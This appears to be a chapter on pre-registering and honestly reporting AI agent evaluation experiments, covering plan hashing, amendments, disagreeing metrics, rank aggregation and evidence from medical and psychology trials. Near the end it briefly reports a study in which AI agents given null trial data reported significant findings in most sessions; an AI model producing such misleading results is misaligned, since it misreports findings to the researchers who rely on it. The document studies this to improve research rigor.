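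A researcher can lock a document without showing it to anyone by publishing its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different string. When the researcher later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This is useful for the list of planted bugs, which has to stay secret until the agents have finished.

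A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed, but not when the researcher wrote it, so someone outside the team has to hold a dated copy of the hash. A version-control system such as Git stores each version of a plan with its hash, but its dates come from the user's own computer. Uploading each version to a registry or another independent service gives better evidence of the date.

None of these methods proves that the experiment hadn't already been run. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest researcher could sign it anyway. Carro and colleagues suggest a stronger safeguard, which is to have outside reviewers comment on the plan before it is final. If the reviewers require even a small change to the method, an experiment that was already run will no longer match the plan.

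A public plan also records experiments that were never run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) contains the full plan for an experiment that needed access to a live system. No such system was available, and the experiment never ran. The paper also reports that one of the plan's safeguards was wrong and had to be removed.

### Plans with stages

For decisions that depend on data the researcher doesn't have yet, a staged plan includes rules of the form "if the pilot shows this, we will do that". In Vaccaro's example, the researchers give the model more context if its accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to a reserve set of harder questions if it is above 90%. The bug-finding plan could include a similar rule for replacing files in which the old agent finds every bug.

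The two proposals differ on when to run the pilot. In Vaccaro's proposal, the registered plan includes the pilot's history, so at least some piloting comes first. Under PREP-Eval, evaluators run pilot tests after registration and document any changes that follow. For a small experiment, it is usually simpler to run the pilot first and then register one complete plan.

PREP-Eval also has evaluators explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before running the planned analysis. They have to report the adjustments, but they may have already seen which arm is ahead when they make them. For a confirmatory claim, it is safer to run the planned analysis first or to explore the data with the arm labels removed.

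### Judging an amendment

Few experiments go exactly to plan. Vaccaro accepts changes that researchers disclose and explain, as do Carro and colleagues. To judge a change, a reader mainly needs to know what the researchers had seen when they made it. If they had seen no results, the results can't have influenced them. If they had seen only pilot runs, the change is still safe as long as those runs stay out of the main analysis. But if they had already compared the arms, the new analysis is normally exploratory, however sensible the reason for it.

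The token-budget experiment had four main amendments.

| Change | Reason | What the researchers had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the confirmatory test from large software projects and a hosted frontier model to short programs and an open model | No money for the hosted model | No runs on the new programs |
| Gave the agent less detailed feedback and reserved fewer tokens for each answer | In a pilot, the agent fixed the program in 26 of 27 runs, mostly in one call | Development runs |
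| Replaced the rule for setting the token limits | Under the old rule, 7 of 11 development programs couldn't afford a first call | Development runs |
| Raised the tightest limit from 766 to 1,000 tokens | 24 of 164 programs couldn't afford a first call | No results that the change affected |

By this account, none of the changes could have favored one arm on the basis of its results. Nabi and colleagues also discarded, without examining them, eight runs already started under the old settings. The first amendment still changed the claim. The original plan would have tested a frontier model on realistic software projects, but the experiment supports a conclusion about an open model repairing short programs, which leaves the original question unanswered.

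The planned analysis also changed. The frozen plan specified a hierarchical logistic regression, which allows for some programs being harder than others. Nabi and colleagues never fitted it and give no reason in the paper. They used a permutation test and a bootstrap by program, which the plan listed as fallbacks. Every arm covered the same programs and seeds, so the simple difference of −2.8 points still estimates the planned quantity, although the regression might have given a somewhat different interval. A plan with a fallback should state when to use it, such as when the main model fails to converge, because otherwise the researcher can choose between the two methods after seeing both results.

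The researchers froze the protocol on August 5, 2026, and include it in the study's archive with a dated log of amendments. They didn't deposit it in an outside registry, so readers have to trust the researchers' own record of the dates. The result offers some reassurance because it went against their hypothesis, and they had no obvious reason to steer toward it.

After one surprising result, Nabi and colleagues ran a new test instead of changing the old one. In a smaller set of programs, telling the agent about the tightest limit had seemed to help by 7.4 points. When they repeated the comparison on the 136 programs, with 408 runs per arm, the difference was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2). The early pattern was probably noise, and amending the plan to make it the main result would have produced a false finding.

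### How other studies handled deviations

An amendment to the plan can come before the results for one part of a study and after them for another. Khosravi and Huo added a measure of how often the agent reaches any conclusion when they had seen the first results from the smaller model but no confirmatory results from the main one. The measure is therefore pre-specified only for the main model. They logged this addition as one of five dated deviations, and they labeled another measure, added after the confirmatory results, as secondary. They also disclose that the paper omits some registered comparisons. Readers can't tell how those turned out, but few would know they existed without the disclosure.

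A registered plan can also include a rule for dropping an arm. Chen studied how often agents' runs collapse, or break down partway through a task, and planned to include an agent from another company. None of that agent's 120 pilot runs collapsed, so Chen dropped it under a stopping rule in the plan. This halved that experiment and left open whether the findings apply to other companies' models. Because the rule came first, readers have little reason to suspect Chen of dropping the arm to improve the results. The pilot still suggests that collapse is much rarer for some agents than for others.

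Chen's correction of the scoring fault is an exception to the principle that late changes are exploratory. It came after thousands of runs and changed the ranking, but others can check the reason for it without relying on the results. Chen repeated every recorded action on a clean database, and all 33,402 responses matched the originals. The 137 runs that had never passed through the faulty code kept their original labels. Chen also published the old and new labels side by side, so readers can see what the correction changed.

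Sometimes the planned analysis is flawed. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied how agents divide a limited number of noisy laboratory measurements between new candidates and repeat tests. In the registered analysis of one protein dataset, GPT-6.1 Sol picked better candidates than a simple scripted strategy, by 0.28 units (0.06 to 0.53). But it had picked the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns, and the analysis counted those as 12 independent successes. When Karim and Keon treated them as one in an unplanned check, the interval widened (−0.01 to 0.74), and they now call the lead uncertain.

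The researchers were right to report the unplanned check, because an analysis fixed in advance can still be wrong. Unplanned analyses deserve the most suspicion when they support a claim that the planned one failed to support, but this one weakened a claim that the researchers could have left unchallenged.

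## Reporting metrics that disagree

A plan specifies which metric the main claim depends on, but the metrics can still disagree. When they do, the researcher has to report the results so that readers can see how strong each one is and which one matters for their purpose.

### What to report

A paper should report every planned metric for every arm, including those on which the new agent did badly. If a planned metric such as win rate is missing, readers can't tell whether the researchers thought it irrelevant or disliked the result. Metrics the researchers added after seeing the results can go in the same table if they are labeled as unplanned.

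Reports should give differences and intervals alongside ranks, because first and second place may be 0.1 or 10 points apart. Krishnamachari recommends giving the size of the difference first, then its 95% interval and the conditions under which it holds, and the p-value last. The interval should be for the paired difference. Separate intervals for the two agents can overlap even when the difference is clear, because each includes the variation in task difficulty that pairing removes.

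*RubricAtlas* (2026), which compares agents that search the web and write research reports, is a good model. Claude came first under both of its judges, ahead of GLM, in second place, by 2.0 points (95% interval −0.7 to 4.7) and 1.0 point (−1.4 to 3.4), but the paper reports both leads as unresolved. The agents in third to seventh place were within 1.5 points of each other under one judge and 0.8 under the other, so their order means little. The researchers also recalculated the ranking under five other weightings, and Claude stayed first each time.

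The confirmatory claim rests on the primary metric, but a secondary result that contradicts it belongs beside it in both the abstract and the results section. Many readers see only the abstract, and McGreivy and Hakim's survey of fluid-mechanics papers suggests that abstracts often omit unfavorable outcomes.

Readers also need to know what each metric measures. Thomas (2026), in *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization*, compared methods for choosing which option to test next when tests are expensive. On a set of drug-response data with a limit of 100 tests, REIGN found the best option 71.5% of the time (Hit@1) and Greedy, a simpler method, 65.2%. But Greedy led on a second metric, the area under a discovery curve (AUC). It is more useful to write that REIGN more often found the best option by the end, while Greedy found strong options sooner, than to write "REIGN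 wins on Hit@1 and Greedy on AUC", which most readers won't understand. A laboratory that might have to stop early can then see that Greedy's lead on the second metric matters to it.

### Four combinations of results

Suppose the plan for the bug-finding experiment names F1 as the primary metric and recall as secondary, and we call a result clear if its 95% interval excludes zero. The table shows invented differences (agent B minus agent A) and a sentence that each combination would support.

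| F1 (primary) | Recall (secondary) | Sentence the data permit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: +0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) | Contrary but unclear: −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) | "B had a higher F1 than A, by 0.08 (0.02 to 0.14). Its recall was 0.03 lower, but the experiment did not settle whether B finds fewer bugs (−0.09 to 0.03)." |
| Unclear: +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Clear: +0.09 (0.03 to 0.15) | "The experiment did not establish a difference in F1 (+0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). B found a larger share of the planted bugs, by 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15), a secondary result that needs its own test." |
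| Clear: +0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) | Clear and opposed: −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.02) | "B had a higher F1 than A, by 0.08 (0.02 to 0.14), but found a smaller share of the planted bugs, by 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12)." |
| Unclear: +0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) | Unclear: −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | "The experiment did not establish which agent has the higher F1 (+0.02, −0.04 to 0.08) or the higher recall (−0.01, −0.07 to 0.05)." |

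A clear gain in F1 with an unclear drop in recall doesn't establish that B improved F1 "without losing recall", because the interval for recall includes a loss of 0.09. That claim would need a non-inferiority test with a margin set in advance.

If B clearly has the higher F1 but clearly finds fewer bugs than A, it must have raised far fewer false alarms. The planned claim about F1 holds, but a title such as "Memory makes agents better at finding bugs" would mislead, because a team that mainly wants to avoid missing bugs should choose A. If neither difference is clear, the researcher shouldn't rank the agents or call them tied.

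The hardest case is an unclear primary result with a clear secondary one, and medical researchers have argued about it for years. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance recap podcast multiple endpoints clinical trials*, a drug that fails to show an effect on its primary endpoints won't get approval, while secondary endpoints can support a primary result or show additional effects. Pocock and Stone (2016), in *The Primary Outcome Fails*, argue that one trial in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease deserved a more constructive interpretation. The p-value for its primary outcome, death from any cause, was 0.052, and all the other outcomes showed significant benefits. MDedge's *Trials offer lessons despite negative primary endpoints* quotes their view that it is "overly simplistic" to call every trial positive or negative according to whether its primary p-value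 is below 0.05.

*Strategies for Reporting of Primary and Secondary Endpoints in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Pocock, Collier and colleagues, 2021) found no consensus on how to select, report and interpret these outcomes. Both sides are reasonable, because they have different decisions in mind. A regulator needs a fixed cutoff because companies would otherwise argue for whichever outcome came out well. A reader who wants to know what a drug does can reasonably treat p-values of 0.052 and 0.048 as almost the same evidence. After a near miss, an agent researcher can serve both readers by stating that the experiment did not establish the primary claim and reporting the estimate with its interval. Agent researchers also have less reason than medical researchers to present a near miss as a success, because a larger agent experiment may take only days.

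Researchers can also be tempted to explain away a missed target. Thomas had a formula for predicting when a method that explores untested options would beat Greedy, and registered predictions for 40 new conditions with a target of 90% accuracy. Only 27 (67.5%) were right. Thomas reports this openly in the introduction, though not in the abstract, and then points out that 15 of 16 predictions (94%) were right in two families of benchmarks. In the other families, 12 of 24 were right. The formula depends on how well earlier results predict new ones, and in those other families they had almost no predictive value. This explanation is plausible, but Thomas offered it after missing the target, so it needs a test on new families of benchmarks before anyone relies on the 94% figure.

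### When nobody fixed a primary metric

Many experiments have no primary metric because nobody thought to name one. The researcher can't fix this afterwards by arguing for one of the metrics, even with a good argument. To report the results honestly, the researcher should give both rankings, name no overall winner and label any explanation as exploratory. The researcher can then choose a primary metric before running a new experiment on fresh tasks. Rerunning the old tasks would not be enough, because although it would deal with chance variation between runs, the result could still depend on which tasks the researcher happened to pick.

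The 20-file example from the section on why metrics disagree can serve as an illustration, treated as an experiment of this kind. A results paragraph for it might read:

> We did not fix a primary metric before the runs, so all of these results are exploratory. Agents A and B attempted the same 20 files, with 100 planted bugs in total, and their ranking depended on the metric. B had the higher F1 on 14 files and A on six, a win rate of 70% for B (95% interval 46 to 88%). B also had the higher mean F1 per file, 0.710 against 0.692, a difference of 0.018 (−0.058 to 0.095). When we pooled the counts from all files, A had the higher F1, 0.731 against 0.611, a difference of 0.121 (−0.002 to 0.181). A found 68 bugs with 18 false alarms, and B found 58 with 32. None of these leads is clear, and we name no overall winner. B did better on every file with two bugs and A on every file with twelve. We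 noticed this pattern only after scoring and do not know its cause. Because our users check whole projects, we will use pooled F1 as the primary metric in a new experiment on 60 fresh files.

The intervals for the two F1 differences come from resampling whole files. An abstract could summarize these results in one sentence: "B scored higher on most files, but A found more bugs in total, and the experiment was too small to establish which agent is better on either measure."

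The paragraph treats the pattern by file size cautiously, although luck is unlikely to explain it. There are 38,760 ways to choose which six of the 20 files A wins, and only one consists of the six large files. Even a researcher who had tried a hundred ways of dividing the files would rarely find a perfect match by chance. The reason size matters is still unknown. Large files have more code as well as more bugs, and either could favor A. A researcher can therefore report an exploratory pattern with some confidence while remaining unsure of its explanation.

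### Huang's pairwise procedure

In September 2026, Huang proposed a procedure for checking whether a published ranking supports the claim that one agent is better than another. It compares two agents at a time, and starts by specifying the tasks, their weights, and who or what decides whether a run succeeded. It then calculates the difference between the agents, with an interval, and assigns the first label in this table that applies.

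| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The claim covers a kind of task that one of the agents never attempted |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert or official labels and a cheaper source of labels pick different winners |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the difference is below a set margin, normally two percentage points |
| Target-sensitive | Changing the weights of the tasks produces a clear winner opposite to the published ranking, or shifts the difference by clearly more than the margin |
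| Stable | None of the above |

Huang tested the labeling procedure on simulated data in which the correct label was known, with 300 repeats for each of the five labels. The procedure assigned the correct label in 95.7% to 100% of repeats. This is evidence that the calculations work as intended, but not that a two-point margin or this order of labels is the best choice.

Among the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified, 39 of the 45 pairs are unresolved, and all 39 get the label "underpowered". Giving each code repository equal weight changed the difference between the two agents by at least two points in 31 of the 45 pairs, but the data were usually too noisy to tell which agent was better.

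On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agent runs scored by experts, the best of four agents depended on the source of the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best by the experts' labels, but GPT-4o was best by the labels of a language model, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini passed 18.0% of the runs that experts had failed, while an automatic checker failed 42.3% of the runs that experts had passed. GPT-4o mini might favor a model from its own developer, but a comparison with one such judge and four agents can't establish that. The top two agents were also close by the experts' labels, with success rates of 30.0% and 27.6% when three groups of tasks counted equally. A fourth group had to be left out because one agent had no runs there, so the results don't support claims about all four groups.

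On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, o4-mini overtakes Claude 3.7 Sonnet once the penalty for cost reaches about five points of success per dollar. That threshold is uncertain because the comparisons on success rate alone were underpowered for all six pairs of the four agents.

The procedure's main weakness is that it uses "underpowered" both for an imprecise result, which more tasks could resolve, and for a difference too small to matter, which more tasks would only confirm. Huang acknowledges this, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell the two apart. The margin also applies only to the estimate, so a "stable" lead of three points may have an interval that starts just above zero. In the 20-file example, B's lead in mean F1 is underpowered in both senses, since its interval includes zero and the lead is only 1.8 points.

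### Merging the rankings into one

Some researchers prefer to combine the metrics into a single ranking. When two metrics disagree about two agents, any method that uses only ranks and treats the metrics equally produces a tie, because each agent has one first place and one second. A third metric would break the tie, but the choice of that metric would determine which agent wins.

With three agents, rankings can conflict in a more complicated way. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied published results for language models on 57 subjects of a multiple-choice test. On formal logic, three models and three metrics gave these results:

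| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (1st) | 0.49 (3rd) | 1.17 (2nd) |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.32 (1st) | 2.00 (3rd) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.41 (2nd) | 1.00 (1st) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so the models can't be ranked by which wins on more metrics in each pair.

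The simplest way to merge the metrics is to average each model's ranks. Here every model has a mean rank of 2, so all three tie. Averaging ranks gives every step in a ranking the same weight, whatever the gap in scores. A model's mean rank also depends on which other models are included, as a pooled win rate does. On a history test, Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a list of 15 models. Llama-2 was less accurate than all of them, yet Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

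The Kemeny consensus is the ranking that disagrees least with the separate rankings. For each possible order $\pi$ of the models, the researcher counts the pairs that each metric $m$ puts the other way round, written $d(\pi,\pi_m)$, and chooses

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_m d(\pi,\pi_m)$$

On formal logic, the order GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 has no disagreements with the ranking by accuracy, two with the ranking by time and two with the ranking by length, for a total of four. The orders by time and by length also total four, so this method ends in a three-way tie as well. If the researcher adds a second accuracy metric that uses slightly different rules for matching answers but ranks the models the same way, the order by accuracy still totals four, the other two rise to six, and GPT-4 comes first. The Kemeny consensus gives each metric equal weight, so counting the same quality twice can change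 the result.

This assumption is more reasonable when several judges rank the same thing. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), language models ranked each other's answers, and the Kemeny method matched human rankings more closely and consistently than the alternatives. Combining the judges' rankings can cancel out their individual errors. But accuracy and speed are different qualities, so a disagreement between them isn't an error that averaging could remove.

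A weighted score uses the sizes of the differences, which ranks discard. GPT-4 is 16 points more accurate than Qwen1.5 and takes 0.17 seconds longer. Few users would give up that much accuracy to save 0.17 seconds or care about a single byte of output, so most would choose GPT-4, and the cycle would not matter to them. But to use a weighted score, the researcher has to decide how much accuracy a second is worth.

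A combined score can rank agents very differently depending on its components and weights. *AgentPulse* (2026) combines benchmark results with signals such as how widely people use an agent. Its ranking of 11 agents ordered 22 of the 55 pairs differently from a ranking based only on benchmarks. The disagreement doesn't make the combined score wrong, because it measures something different, but a buyer who cares only about performance shouldn't use it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) also combines several components into one score, and it checks the ranking under other formulas. The leader and the top three never changed, and no agent moved more than two places. Any paper that reports a combined score should include a similar check.

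### What Arrow's theorem implies

Researchers who merge rankings often cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Applied to metrics, it concerns rules that turn the rankings from two or more metrics into one overall ranking of three or more agents. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent order, without cycles.
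- If every metric puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the metrics rank A against B, and not on any third agent.
- No single metric decides every comparison.

Majority voting fails the condition about cycles, while mean rank and the Kemeny consensus fail the condition about third agents. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two agents. It also doesn't rule out weighted scores, because it covers only methods that ignore the size of differences, as *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out. A weighted score on fixed scales never reverses the order of two agents when a third is added, but it can if the researcher rescales each metric so that the best agent in the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

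The theorem also does not imply that rankings will conflict in a particular experiment. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but only by searching for them. In a systematic test of 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent order 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The order was always consistent when the metrics were three versions of accuracy, and 80.84% of the time when they were accuracy, time and length. When there is no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats each of the others by majority. If there is none, the researcher can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

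Choosing a primary metric deliberately violates the last condition, because that metric alone decides every comparison. Arrow called this dictatorship. It would be unfair to the other voters in an election, but metrics have no interests, so the only objection here is that the primary metric may be the wrong one for the decision, which is a reason to choose it carefully in advance.

### Showing the agents that no other beats

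An agent is Pareto-dominated if another agent is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A researcher can avoid weights and votes by removing only the dominated agents and letting each reader choose from the shortlist that remains.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) reports its results without a combined score. It tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep customer records and handle orders and complaints. One chart has a column for each metric and a line connecting each system's ranks, so readers can see where two systems change order from one metric to the next. The table shows some of these ranks, with "=" for ties, and adds the cost of the run.

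| System | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Customer support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 2 | 3= | 3= | 2 | $191.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5= | 8= | 7 | 2 | 5= | $72.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5= | 3= | 3= | 9 | 5= | $106.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 6= | 6 | 10= | 8= | $4.77 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 1 | No list price |

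Claude Sonnet 5 did better on hard tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on easy ones, but a single score would show them as equal because each completed 451 tasks. A company choosing a customer support agent would also want to know about Muse Glimmer 30B, which ranks twelfth across all tasks.

Of the 13 systems with a price, the only ones undominated on overall success and cost are GPT-4.1 Nano (at $2.14), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 is dominated because it cost almost twelve times as much as Gemini and completed five fewer tasks. Adding customer support as a third metric makes Opus undominated, since it completed 82 of the 125 support tasks and Gemini completed 79. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance, so a shortlist of undominated systems needs uncertainty intervals, just as a ranking does.

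A shortlist of agents that no other agent dominates rules out fewer candidates as the number of metrics grows. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) scored three agents on 62 tasks along eight dimensions. Codex led on six, DSH on coverage and OpenClaw on efficiency. None dominates another, so a reader still has to decide which dimensions matter.

Showing metrics side by side can also keep readers from misreading any one of them. In the CRM study, Nemotron Super 3 120B obeyed explicit prohibitions most often, in 95.2% of the tasks that had them, but ranked 14th on overall success. It also used its tools the least, and an agent that does little has fewer chances to do something forbidden.

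Ranks exaggerate small differences, and the top eight systems in this study were within 2.88 percentage points of each other. Banerjee and colleagues therefore include a second chart that shows every system's actual value on each metric. They also ran the whole benchmark three times. Gemini came first each time, while systems with similar scores often changed places.

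## Whether pre-registration works

In theory, fixing one test in advance keeps the false-positive rate at 5%. How well pre-registration works in practice depends on whether researchers write specific plans, whether they follow them, and whether anyone checks. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and psychology.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). They recalculated each result in the same way and called it null if the 95% interval included no effect.

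| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0005). But every later trial was publicly registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that trials used placebos about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely explanation. They could not rule out better routine care, which leaves a new drug less room to help, or the institute's greater role in designing the later trials. They state that their data don't allow a causal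 conclusion.

The earlier and later trials in their list also tended to measure different outcomes. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an intermediate measure as their primary outcome, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to change. This can't explain the whole decline, though, because about half of the earlier trials that counted such events also found a benefit.

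In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. Without a declared primary outcome, the investigators could have reported those trials as successes. This does not show that investigators in the earlier trials switched outcomes.

### Registered reports and ordinary plans

In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen standard papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

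A short calculation shows how odd the 96% is. If a share $\varphi$ of the tested hypotheses are true, and researchers report every result of a test at the 5% level, then

$$\text{share of positive results}=\varphi\times\text{power}+(1-\varphi)\times0.05$$

With 80% power, the share of positive results can't exceed 80%, even if every hypothesis is true. Psychologists often have less power than that, so some kind of selection almost certainly produced the 96%. The 44% in registered reports is what we would expect if about half of the hypotheses were true.

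The comparison doesn't show whether the selection happened during analysis or publication. If 44% of all studies came out positive, and every positive study but only one in 30 negative studies were published, 96% of published studies would be positive even without p-hacking. Registered reports fix the analysis in advance, but they also remove the journal's reason to prefer positive results, and the comparison can't separate these two effects. Researchers may also choose registered reports when they doubt the hypothesis.

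The evidence is weaker for plans that no journal reviews. One matched comparison paired 193 pre-registered psychology studies that had earned a badge or a prize with unregistered papers on related topics from the same year. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The estimate is imprecise, with a 99% interval compatible with about 55% to 79% in the pre-registered group. Average effect sizes were smaller with pre-registration (correlations of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not significant. The groups differed clearly in planning. A power analysis supported the sample size in 55% of the pre-registered studies and 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 people against 116.

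Vaccaro cites early evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This is well supported for registered reports but not for ordinary pre-registration, since the earlier comparisons that found fewer positive results all included registered reports. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) set out to build a database of closely matched pairs because there was still relatively little evidence on whether registered reports reduce bias. Matching does not rule out the possibility that researchers who volunteer to pre-register are more careful to begin with.

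### Switched outcomes in medical journals

Even compulsory registration does little if nobody compares the paper with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against a protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

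Undisclosed changes were still common:

- The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary ones.
- They added 365 new outcomes without saying so, or 5.4 per trial.
- In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction.

All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* each rejected every letter it received.

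*COMPare* has no group of unregistered trials, so it can't measure whether registration reduces switching. It also didn't test whether the switches favored significant results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review in which eight earlier studies tested this and found that switching favored significant outcomes in half the trials. The project does show that anyone can detect switching by comparing a trial's report with its dated plan, which took one to seven hours per trial. A small agent experiment has far fewer outcomes, so the same check might take a few minutes.

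### The retraction of a paper in favor of rigor

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings using large samples, pre-registration and open materials, then tried to replicate one another's results. The replications succeeded 86% of the time, which Protzko and colleagues credited to these methods.

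Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that the plan's hypotheses did not include this central claim. Writers at Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, reported that the project's public archive in March 2024 held a plan for analyzing the replications, but they could find none for the claim that rigor had caused the success. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The authors agreed to the retraction because the paper had wrongly stated that the whole project was pre-registered, but they disputed the editors' other concerns.

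Several of the authors were leading advocates of pre-registration, so expertise and good intentions evidently don't prevent this mistake. Pre-registration supports only the claims in the plan, but readers may assume that "pre-registered" covers everything in the paper. A better plan would not have made the causal claim valid either. All four laboratories used the whole package of methods, with no comparison arm, so the 86% could also reflect the choice of findings that were easy to replicate. The retraction is therefore evidence about one paper's claims and doesn't count against rigorous methods.

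### Evidence from machine learning

As their own safeguard, machine-learning researchers keep test data apart until the end. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this isn't enough, because a researcher can still choose the question and the metric after seeing how well a model does. Their example comes from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will reach ten shares is right almost 100% of the time, since very few posts get that far. On the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first and drop the second.

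Hofman and colleagues propose a two-step pre-registration template. Before training, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the metrics, the baselines and how the data will be split. The researcher then registers again before opening the test data. Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers use the template on a practice problem and interviewed them about it. Several might have produced biased estimates if they had not followed the protocol. This is useful evidence that the template catches real mistakes, but it comes from interviews about an exercise, and there was no control group working without the template.

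Conferences on computer vision and machine learning have hosted workshops to promote pre-registration, including one at NeurIPS in 2021. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) wrote in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that these workshops did not yet seem to have changed what researchers do.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether pre-registration works for experiments on AI agents, only single cases. In the token-budget experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the plan kept an attractive 4.4-point gain from becoming the main reported result. Thomas registered a target of 90% accuracy and had to report 67.5%. The plan seems to have worked in both studies, but researchers who write one may also be the least likely to mislead without it.

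A proper test of pre-registration could be fairly small. Gunsilius and colleagues gave AI agents data from a trial in which nothing had an effect, and the agents reported a significant finding in at least 54% of sessions. Someone could repeat this experiment and, in a randomly chosen half of the sessions, require the agents to register a single test before opening the data. If that cut the rate from 54% to 5%, about 20 sessions in each arm would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply to AI agents and might not carry over to human researchers.

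### Objections and replies

Some researchers think that experiments with language models are too cheap for pre-registration to matter. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who use language models as simulated participants in economics. They wrote that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can keep trying until something works. She also points out that researchers widely endorse registries for reviews of published studies, even though those analyses cost almost nothing.

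Her reply succeeds, but the objection fits agent experiments poorly anyway. If the arms are equal, a researcher who reruns a whole experiment until the new agent wins significantly will need 40 attempts on average. That costs $40 at $1 per attempt, but $24,000 to $200,000 at the $600 to $5,000 estimated earlier for a small agent experiment. Rescoring a finished log costs almost nothing, so the scoring is the most important thing to register for agent experiments. Cheap runs do have one advantage, which is that a researcher can afford to retest an unexpected finding on fresh tasks.

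A harder objection is that researchers can explore first and register afterwards. Søgaard and colleagues illustrate this in a fictional dialogue, where Hippocrates studies ten wounded soldiers, sees which of his two hypotheses fits, and registers only that one. Vaccaro would address this by requiring researchers to disclose their pilot history and share their raw outputs, which makes lying riskier. This helps with honest researchers who would otherwise forget or omit what they tried, but it can't stop someone who is determined to cheat.

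The skeptic in the dialogue adds that if researchers must register before the data exist, each dataset supports only one registered study, and few papers on language processing introduce new data. This is a serious problem for public benchmarks, where dozens of earlier results are already known. It is easier to solve in a small agent experiment, because the researcher can register the plan before drawing the files and planting the bugs, so nobody can have explored the tasks beforehand. Preferably, an outsider chooses the random seed.

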